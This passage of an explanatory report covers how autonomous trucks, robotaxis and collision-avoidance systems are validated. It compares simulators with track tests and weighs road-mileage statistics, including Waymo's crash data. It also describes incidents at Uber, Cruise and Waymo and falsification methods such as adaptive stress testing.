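| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests. One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to make about 25 runs, so they could not have tested anywhere near 1,294 cases there. But the eight runs in the top row repeat only two cases. The other main group of unsafe simulations, in which the pedestrian set off late, was not tested on the track because the equipment could not easily reproduce it. The experiment also included only five safe cases, so it provides little evidence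 of how many failures the simulator missed.

Individual distances in simulation matched poorly with those on the track. In one case, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Another case gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs. Even in a "clearly safe" case, the car came within 2.79 metres, just outside the limit.

Some of this variation arose because the testers started the dummy by hand. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. On a scale where 1 means two paths are a metre apart all the way, the real and simulated paths differed by 0.9 to 1.4, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from the simulator rather than from chance. For example, the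 simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modelled the effect of a slight slope inaccurately.

Fremont and colleagues also examined what caused the six unsafe runs. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In one run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner kept switching between giving way and going first. This switching can appear in simulation even if the simulated images are imperfect, whereas a missed pedestrian may depend on small details of how the dummy looks to the sensors.

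### Which drone bugs need the real world

Another way to measure the gap is to start from known bugs and ask whether a simulator could have revealed them. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, did this for 228 bugs that ArduPilot's developers had fixed. They expected most to be impractical to reproduce in simulation, but found the opposite:

| What the bug needs before it shows | Bugs out of 228 |
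|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Particular settings | 81 |

Settings mattered far more than the simulator's realism. A team that tests only one configuration in a perfect simulator could miss many of the 81 bugs in the last row. One bug that Timperley and colleagues reproduced took only four commands to trigger. If the operator armed a drone (made its motors ready) twice and then disarmed it, the drone would not arm again.

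In most cases, however, Timperley and colleagues judged a bug by reading the developers' fix and did not run the faulty version. The list also contains only bugs that somebody found and fixed, and simple bugs are easier to find. They acknowledge that more complicated systems may have bugs that are harder to simulate. ArduPilot follows relatively simple control rules, so the result applies better to the truck's braking code than to a network that interprets camera images.

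Simulating a bug is also not enough to detect it. Any test can detect a crash, but only six of the bugs were likely to cause one. Another 205 changed the vehicle's behaviour, and a tester needs a description of correct behaviour to recognise them.

### Runs and simulators that disagree

A simulated test can give different results when repeated, which makes it harder to interpret. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 standard scenarios in CARLA without changing the driving software, and the verdict varied from run to run in 43.6% of them. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the verdict varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but the driving program was also much simpler, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

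*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes of varying results, including programs that run at the same time, neural networks whose response times vary, and delayed messages. A real truck has some of these too. Fixing the timing in the simulator makes tests repeatable, but it can hide a failure that occurs only when a message arrives late.

Testers can instead repeat each test, though they may need many runs. If a cut-in ends in a collision 20% of the time, the chance that five runs all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Testers need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A regression test that runs once after each update can therefore miss a new fault, or lead testers to blame the update for a collision that the old version would also have had.

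Test results also differ between simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco tested the same lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures from tests in a single simulator also appeared in a second. When a program ran each test in two simulators and favoured tests that failed in both, the share rose to 70%.

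One approach is to run tests in several simulators and treat a failure as genuine if it occurs in all of them. This is a sensible way to decide which failures to investigate first, but a failure that occurs in every simulator may still not occur in reality. If none of the simulators models spray from wet roads, for example, all their results will ignore it. And when only one simulator shows a failure, that simulator may be the only one that models the cause correctly.

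Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones in *SimFusion*. The simple kind tells the driving software exactly where obstacles are and moves the vehicle by basic equations. The detailed kind models the vehicle's physics more fully and, for one of the two driving systems, generates laser readings from which the software must detect obstacles. Over 592 scenarios, the verdicts matched 78.5% of the time for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. These figures overstate agreement on failures, because nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and when one reported a failure, the other usually did not. According to the paper, the simple simulators mostly erred by missing failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

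In the cut-in test, the simple simulator ran an average of 612 tests in each two-and-a-half-hour session, but none produced a failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. The detailed simulator ran only 320 tests in the same time but found 129 failures. RoboticLab recommends that testers first use a simple simulator to find risky situations and then examine those in a detailed one, but in this test the first step would have led them to the wrong situations.

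In *SimFusion*, a program learns where a simple simulator and a detailed one tend to agree, and sends only those tests to the simple one. Across all the scenarios, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. The method is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. When Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues reran a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

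### Scenarios written by language models

Someone has to describe a test before a simulator can run it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of description: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario might be only "a car cuts in ahead of a truck". An abstract one states the relations between the vehicles formally, a logical one gives ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres, and a concrete one fixes every value. Turning a functional scenario into a concrete one takes a lot of routine programming, which language models can now do.

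Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to add a given fault to an existing driving scenario. They prepared 600 examples, using runs on their hardware rig to correct the model's drafts, and tested it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault. For the system with separate perception and planning, an untrained model asked once wrote a usable program about 55% of the time (68% of its programs compiled, and 81% of those ran), while the trained model did so about 89% of the time.

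A generated test can run without errors and still give the wrong result. With 10% of pictures lost, the overtaking tests generated by the model gave a success rate of 62.3%, compared with 54.6% for tests that engineers prepared by hand. The model's tests reproduced the general trend but overstated the system's success rate by almost eight percentage points. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model prepares tests 72 times faster than engineers.

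In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose using language models for the whole process. A model would draft the scenario from a developer's request, translate it into commands for a simulator, and interpret the recorded results. In their example, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, in gusty wind and with poor satellite reception. The model would use the flight record to suggest why, then generate further tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of reception.

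Agrawal and colleagues say that automating this work could save 50% to 80% of validation effort. They base this figure on initial interviews with practitioners and present an early design without measurements. The interviews do suggest that engineers spend much of their time setting up tests and reading logs, but they cannot show how much of that time engineers would then spend checking the model's work.

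Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may produce a made-up explanation or reduce a failure with several causes to a single simple account. They want each explanation to cite specific events and times in the record, and they want developers to review it. The further tests help developers check an explanation. If it attributes the failure to wind, a developer can rerun the flight in still air and see whether the drone still loses the person. Such reruns don't show whether the original combination of trees, wind and poor reception is likely to occur in real use.

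### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the rules for how light falls and how other drivers behave. A learned simulator is a neural network that learns these patterns from recordings. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built one called the Waymo World Model on top of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, by rearranging the road, or by making the vehicle act differently. For example, they could take a recording of one car cutting in front of another and ask for the same manoeuvre in snow.

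Researchers measure the realism of behaviour and of images in such simulators differently. Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition that measures the realism of behaviour. Each entrant's program receives the start of a recorded traffic scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers then use the spread of these versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was, for features such as speed, distance to other road users and leaving the road. If the real driver braked sharply, a simulator in which the driver brakes sharply in 16 of the 32 versions scores better on that feature than one in which the driver never does.

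This method scores a simulator on how well it reproduces the variety of human driving, but recordings are mostly of uneventful traffic. A simulator can therefore score well overall while inaccurately simulating how people react in the last second before a crash.

A common method for checking simulated images compares statistical features of a large set of them with those of real images. It can show that the images look right in general but miss an error in a detail that matters for driving the truck, such as the reflection of a brake light on a wet road. A more direct test is to run the truck's perception software on a real recording and on the simulator's reconstruction of it, and count how often the detections differ. This test requires a real recording, so engineers who simulate a ladder falling from the car ahead can't check the result this way until they have recorded a real ladder falling,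 for example on a test track.

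## What miles on the road can show

A truck tested in ordinary traffic meets real spray, brake lights and drivers, so the results don't depend on how well a simulator models them. Dangerous cut-ins also occur as often as they do in use. Counting the truck's crashes is a black-box method. The drawbacks are that other road users are exposed to each failure before the engineers know about it, and that rare failures take a very long time to appear.

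### Miles without a failure

Suppose the truck has probability *p* of failing on each mile, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance that it completes *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p* once

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*,

because a truck that fails at rate *p* or more would rarely produce such a clean record. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* miles. The 95% does not mean that the truck is 95% likely to be safe enough. It means that a truck exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty.

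Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of calculation to deaths on American roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their starting figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and

*n* ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

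### Why a modest improvement takes billions

A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Suppose instead that a fleet really is 20% safer, and its makers want to prove that it is safer at all. If *h* is the human death rate, human drivers would cause *hn* deaths in *n* miles on average and the fleet 0.8*hn*. The fleet's actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(0.8*hn*). At 95% confidence, the difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

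0.2*hn* ≥ 1.645 √(0.8*hn*), so *n* ≥ 54/*h* ≈ 5 billion miles.

By then human drivers would have caused about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet would still have only a 50% chance of passing, because its death count is as likely to come out above 43 as below. An 80% chance of passing requires about 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the figure of 5 billion miles to RAND, which published Kalra and Paddock's report. It objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With 43 expected deaths the error is slight, but the objection is right for larger improvements. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the same formula gives only 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with a perfect record has to drive 275 million.

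Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Accelerated testing reduces the miles needed by presenting dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. Another option is to count injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and fleets are now large enough for researchers to assess safety this way.

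### Injuries in Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
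| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths together, the counts are only 3 and 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%.

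The results have also held up as the miles accumulated. In 2025, at 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. By June 2026 the figures were 93% and 86%, based mostly on miles that weren't included in the 2025 figures.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, so a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a valuable check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, whereas the figures for human drivers come from police records. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe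 for 22%. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's was about 50 million miles in that period.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
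| Vehicle behind hits the Waymo car | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The two intervals that include 1 are compatible with no difference. The evidence for a reduction in injuries is much stronger. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no recorded injuries, but counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's rate 72% below the human rate.

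### Empty cars and company reports

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined how much this affects injury rates, using reports from every company that files them. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with people inside, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap.

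That gap concerns how harmful a crash is once it happens, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang gave them to a language model and asked which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model gave that answer for only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions, so their count of two crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead may be too low. Jang's estimate uses the recorded points of contact and is still favourable to the driverless vehicles.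 In the more serious rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. Part of the difference comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

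Geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Waymo's weighting is fairer to taxis that drive mostly downtown, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen. Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day.

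Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so comparing robotaxis with them shows what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving. A robotaxi can beat that average and still make mistakes that an attentive person would not. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe".

The figures also come from particular places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars in Waymo's data drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and none of the cities gets much snow. When Waymo began driving in Austin, its rate of reportable crashes was slightly above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. Its later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes.

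### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had no fatal crash over that distance about one time in three, so Waymo's record was weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. One or no fatal crashes for Waymo would have been good evidence of an improvement. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for statistical significance. Its combined category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless deaths are among the cases still waiting for a police report.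 A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 15% of the time.

The mileage is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they drive. They plausibly cause fewer deaths too, since crashes violent enough to set off an airbag have become much rarer, but the mileage does not yet prove this.

### Miles from software that no longer exists

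All these calculations treat the robotaxi as one system with one failure rate, although its software keeps changing. Waymo pools miles from different software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results, and notes that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but much less so for predicting how next month's software will perform.

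In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. A release that stays in use for eight weeks would collect about 16 million miles. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, the zero-failure bound could rule out only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human figure that Kalra and Paddock used. Injuries are easier to monitor. At Waymo's average rate, 16 million miles would include about 11 injury crashes, and a release that doubled the rate would have about 21. Engineers would probably notice the increase, but only after more people had been hurt.

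*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If the miles are too few to support a claim about software that never changes, they cannot support it for software that does. But miles that would be enough in the best case may still be too few for the current release.

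### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

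The car would have passed a sensing test that checked only whether it had detected something. Engineers could have described the missing hazard in one line and then simulated it with thousands of different crossings. More test miles might not have revealed the omission, because an attentive safety driver brakes before the software's mistake becomes a crash. To learn from such moments, engineers have to replay them in simulation and see what the car would have done without the driver.

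### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. In its recall report, Cruise attributed the dragging to its collision detection software, which had misclassified the impact as one to the side of the car. Pulling over would have been the right response to a side impact.

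Ordinary driving almost never tests what a car does after hitting someone. Suppose such a collision happens once in 10 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car responds wrongly less than one time in ten, engineers would need 29 collisions with no wrong responses, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Those collisions would take about 290 million miles of driving and would injure 29 people. On a test track, Fremont and colleagues made about 25 runs with a dummy in half a day.

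Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which later fined the company. Researchers who use those reports therefore cannot assume they are complete. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the one in Tempe were enough to shut down driverless programmes, despite the miles both companies had driven.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping, while the lights were still flashing. The company explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for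 a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way.

Ebert and Weyrich's procedure for choosing regression tests is meant to catch this kind of side effect. Repeating a simulated stop for a school bus after the update might have exposed the problem, provided that the simulated bus stayed long enough for the car to try to move from where it had stopped.

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles a month before the release, but on earlier software. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and identified the fault in October, while examining a rise in such incidents. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in any of the crash rates above.

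The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the system on the road also includes the remote assistant.

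Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. This shows that passing a validation test for the known fault was not enough, though it does not show that the update made matters worse, because the fleet had far longer to accumulate incidents afterwards.

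Something similar happened on freeways that year. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Within days of another update, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, so even a crash count that included freeways would not have revealed the problem.

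## Searching for failures in a black-box system

Waymo learned of its cars' faults around waiting school buses and closed freeway lanes only after the cars had met them in ordinary traffic. In a simulator, engineers can look for such situations deliberately. A program chooses disturbances, such as another driver's manoeuvres or errors in the truck's sensors, and uses the result of each run to choose more dangerous disturbances for the next.

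In Corso and colleagues' notation, the program picks a sequence of disturbances **x**, one for each moment of the run, and the simulator turns it into a sequence of states *f*(**x**). A safety property *ψ* separates acceptable from unacceptable runs. Falsification means finding an **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates *ψ*. In the cut-in test, **x** might be the other car's steering and acceleration, and *ψ* might be "the truck and the car never touch".

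There are too many sequences to try them all. If the other car has ten options at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ possible cut-ins.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

Engineers learn nothing from some failures. If the simulated car may move in any way, it can swerve into the truck from half a metre away, and no software could prevent the crash. Engineers can therefore take on the harder problem of finding the sequence with the highest likelihood *p*(**x**) among all those that end in failure. The likelihoods come from recordings of real traffic or from experts' estimates, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of those sources.

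*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives another reason to look for the most likely failure, which is that its likelihood is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their total. A thousand failures that are each half as likely as the most likely one are together 500 times as likely as it is, so finding the most likely failure does not give the failure rate.

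### Robustness: how close a run came to failing

If every run passes, pass/fail results cannot guide the search toward a failure. Most programs therefore use a score called robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the property. It is positive when the run satisfies the property and negative when the run violates it.

Take the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If *d*ₕ and *d*ᵥ are the two distances, the robustness of a flight is

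min over time of max(*d*ₕ − 500, *d*ᵥ − 100).

The formula uses the larger of the two margins because either distance alone is enough to keep the aircraft apart. It then takes the minimum because the worst moment decides whether the flight was safe. Suppose these are the worst moments of three flights:

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Robustness |
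|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 feet | 80 feet | 150 | −20 | 150 |
| 450 feet | 120 feet | −50 | 20 | 20 |
| 450 feet | 80 feet | −50 | −20 | −20 |

Only the third flight breaks the rule. A search would normally start from the second flight rather than the first, because 20 is closer to zero than 150.

That choice could be a mistake, because the first flight may have been closer to failure. Aircraft approaching each other at 600 feet per second cover 150 feet in a quarter of a second, whereas an aircraft descending at 25 feet per second needs 0.8 seconds to lose 20 feet. The score also reflects only the larger margin. If the aircraft in the first flight had been 10 feet apart vertically instead of 80, the score would still have been 150, giving the search no indication that it was closer to finding a failure. Corso and colleagues suggest putting the quantities on a common scale, but engineers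 can do this only if they know how far each one can vary.

### Three ways to search

Optimisation treats the whole sequence as a single object and tries to lower its score. In simulated annealing, for example, the program changes a cut-in slightly and simulates it again. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by *Δ*, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−*βΔ*), which is 37% when *β* is 0.1 and *Δ* is 10. Accepting some worse results helps the program avoid getting stuck. Otherwise, it might keep making the car cut in closer, with the truck always stopping just in time, and miss a gentler cut-in on a bend that causes a failure.

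Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that take a long time to run. It fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far, then chooses the next run where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. The usual models become unwieldy when there are many disturbances or many runs.

Tree search builds sequences one step at a time, so that many runs can share a beginning. A common version, the rapidly-exploring random tree, repeats four steps:

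1. Pick a random state, such as "car 8 metres ahead, 3 metres per second slower".
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to it.
3. Look for a disturbance that leads from there towards the target.
4. Simulate that disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

This pushes the search into situations it has not yet visited. According to the Stanford AI Lab, researchers used it to find failures of an adaptive cruise control system in which the car ahead moved in complicated ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

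Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current state. A learned policy might move the car sideways just as the truck begins to accelerate. Because the policy reacts to what the truck does, it can still work when the simulator behaves a little differently each time.

| Method | What it needs from the simulator | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
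| Optimisation | A score for each complete run | Long runs, since the number of sequences grows exponentially; scores with many dead ends |
| Rapidly-exploring random tree | The state at every step, and a way back to earlier states | Simulators that cannot repeat a run exactly; long runs; states that no disturbance can reach |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually the state at every step, plus the ability to reset and step forward | Small budgets of runs; badly chosen training settings |

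### The ARCH-COMP contest

Researchers compare falsification tools every year in a contest called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts to falsify each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

Two of the requirements show how much the results vary. The first requires a car with an automatic gearbox to stay below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds, and the tool controls the throttle and brake. The second is a complicated timing rule about the gaps in a line of five cars, and the tool drives only the first car. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took.

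| Tool | Method | Speed limit | Gaps between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random inputs | 0 | 10 (37) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hints from engineers | 0 | 10 (92) |
| Part-X | Optimisation that divides up the input space | 10 (31) | 10 (30) |
| ForeSee | Tree search combined with optimisation | 8 (473) | 10 (52) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (5) |
| GLLMPro | Suggestions from a language model | 10 (1) | 7 (251) |

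Random testing found no violations of the speed limit in 15,000 simulations, while three tools found one in every attempt. But random testing was better than ATheNA, ForeSee and GLLMPro at finding violations of the requirement on gaps between cars. Researchers who test a new search method only on problems where random testing does well can easily overestimate how much the search contributes.

The type of method does little to predict whether it will find a failure. ATheNA and Part-X both use optimisation, but on the speed limit requirement one never found a failure and the other always did. ForeSee uses tree search to choose which part of the requirement to try to violate, rather than to choose the car's movements. This keeps a quantity with large values from masking the others.

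GLLMPro sends the requirement, the names of the inputs and the earlier scores to GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, which proposes new inputs. Its first proposal broke the speed limit in all ten attempts, probably because the names "throttle" and "brake" suggest how to make a car go fast. ATheNA's engineers had built the same hint into its score, but ATheNA still failed to break the limit. The language model's advantage disappeared when the requirement concerned the gaps between cars, where the input names don't suggest a solution.

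Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. The teams ran their own tools on their own computers, and some adjusted their tools for each problem. Not all had the same budget, as Part-X could use 2,000 simulations and CRLFal only 100. The test systems are also much simpler than the software of a commercial truck.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It gives the search program a reward after every step and at the end of the run, and the program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the reward has three parts:

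- At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failure.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of a crash's total probability. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances that each have probability 0.1, for a total probability of 0.001. Another needs two with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.001, for a total of 0.00025. The step rewards add up to −6.9 for the first crash and −8.3 for the second, so the first scores higher. The bonus has to be large enough for even a very unlikely failure to score higher than a safe run.

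### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision avoidance system. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software only as a compiled program that took in measurements and returned advisories. Its internal state was hidden, so the search could not save the state partway through a flight and return to it later.

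They got round this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer's "random" choices follow from a starting number called a seed, so the same seeds reproduce the same flight. The search chose a seed for each second of the flight, which determined how the pilots manoeuvred. To return to the twentieth second, it replayed the first 20 seeds. Stanford AI Lab suggests this approach for organisations that do not want to expose how their system works.

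Seeds have no useful order, so the program could not improve one by changing it slightly. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which records how well flights turned out after each choice. At each branch it picks the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the estimated reward after that seed, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the seed, and *c* is a constant, here 100. Suppose the program has tried seed A 50 times with an estimated reward of −40, and seed B twice with −60. The formula gives about −12 for A and 81 for B, so the program tries B again even though it looks worse so far. As the visits add up, the second term shrinks and the estimated reward decides.

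The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. A near-collision means that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same amount of computing time found none. The simulated sensors were perfect, and pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

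The 18 cases had several causes:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. The pilot then obeyed an advisory to climb, but from below the other aircraft.
- One aircraft turned sharply or was climbing or descending very fast, which left less time to respond.
- A pilot moved the opposite way during the delay before obeying.
- An aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass.

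Most near-collisions combined more than one of these. Lee and colleagues judged them all very rare in practice. The last kind should be even rarer than the simulation implies, because real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic that the simulator left out. The 18% figure is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to bring the aircraft together and the program then looked for the worst manoeuvres.

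Designers could prevent some of these cases by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would also interrupt many more flights that were never in danger. Knowing how likely each failure is helps them decide whether preventing it justifies the extra interruptions.

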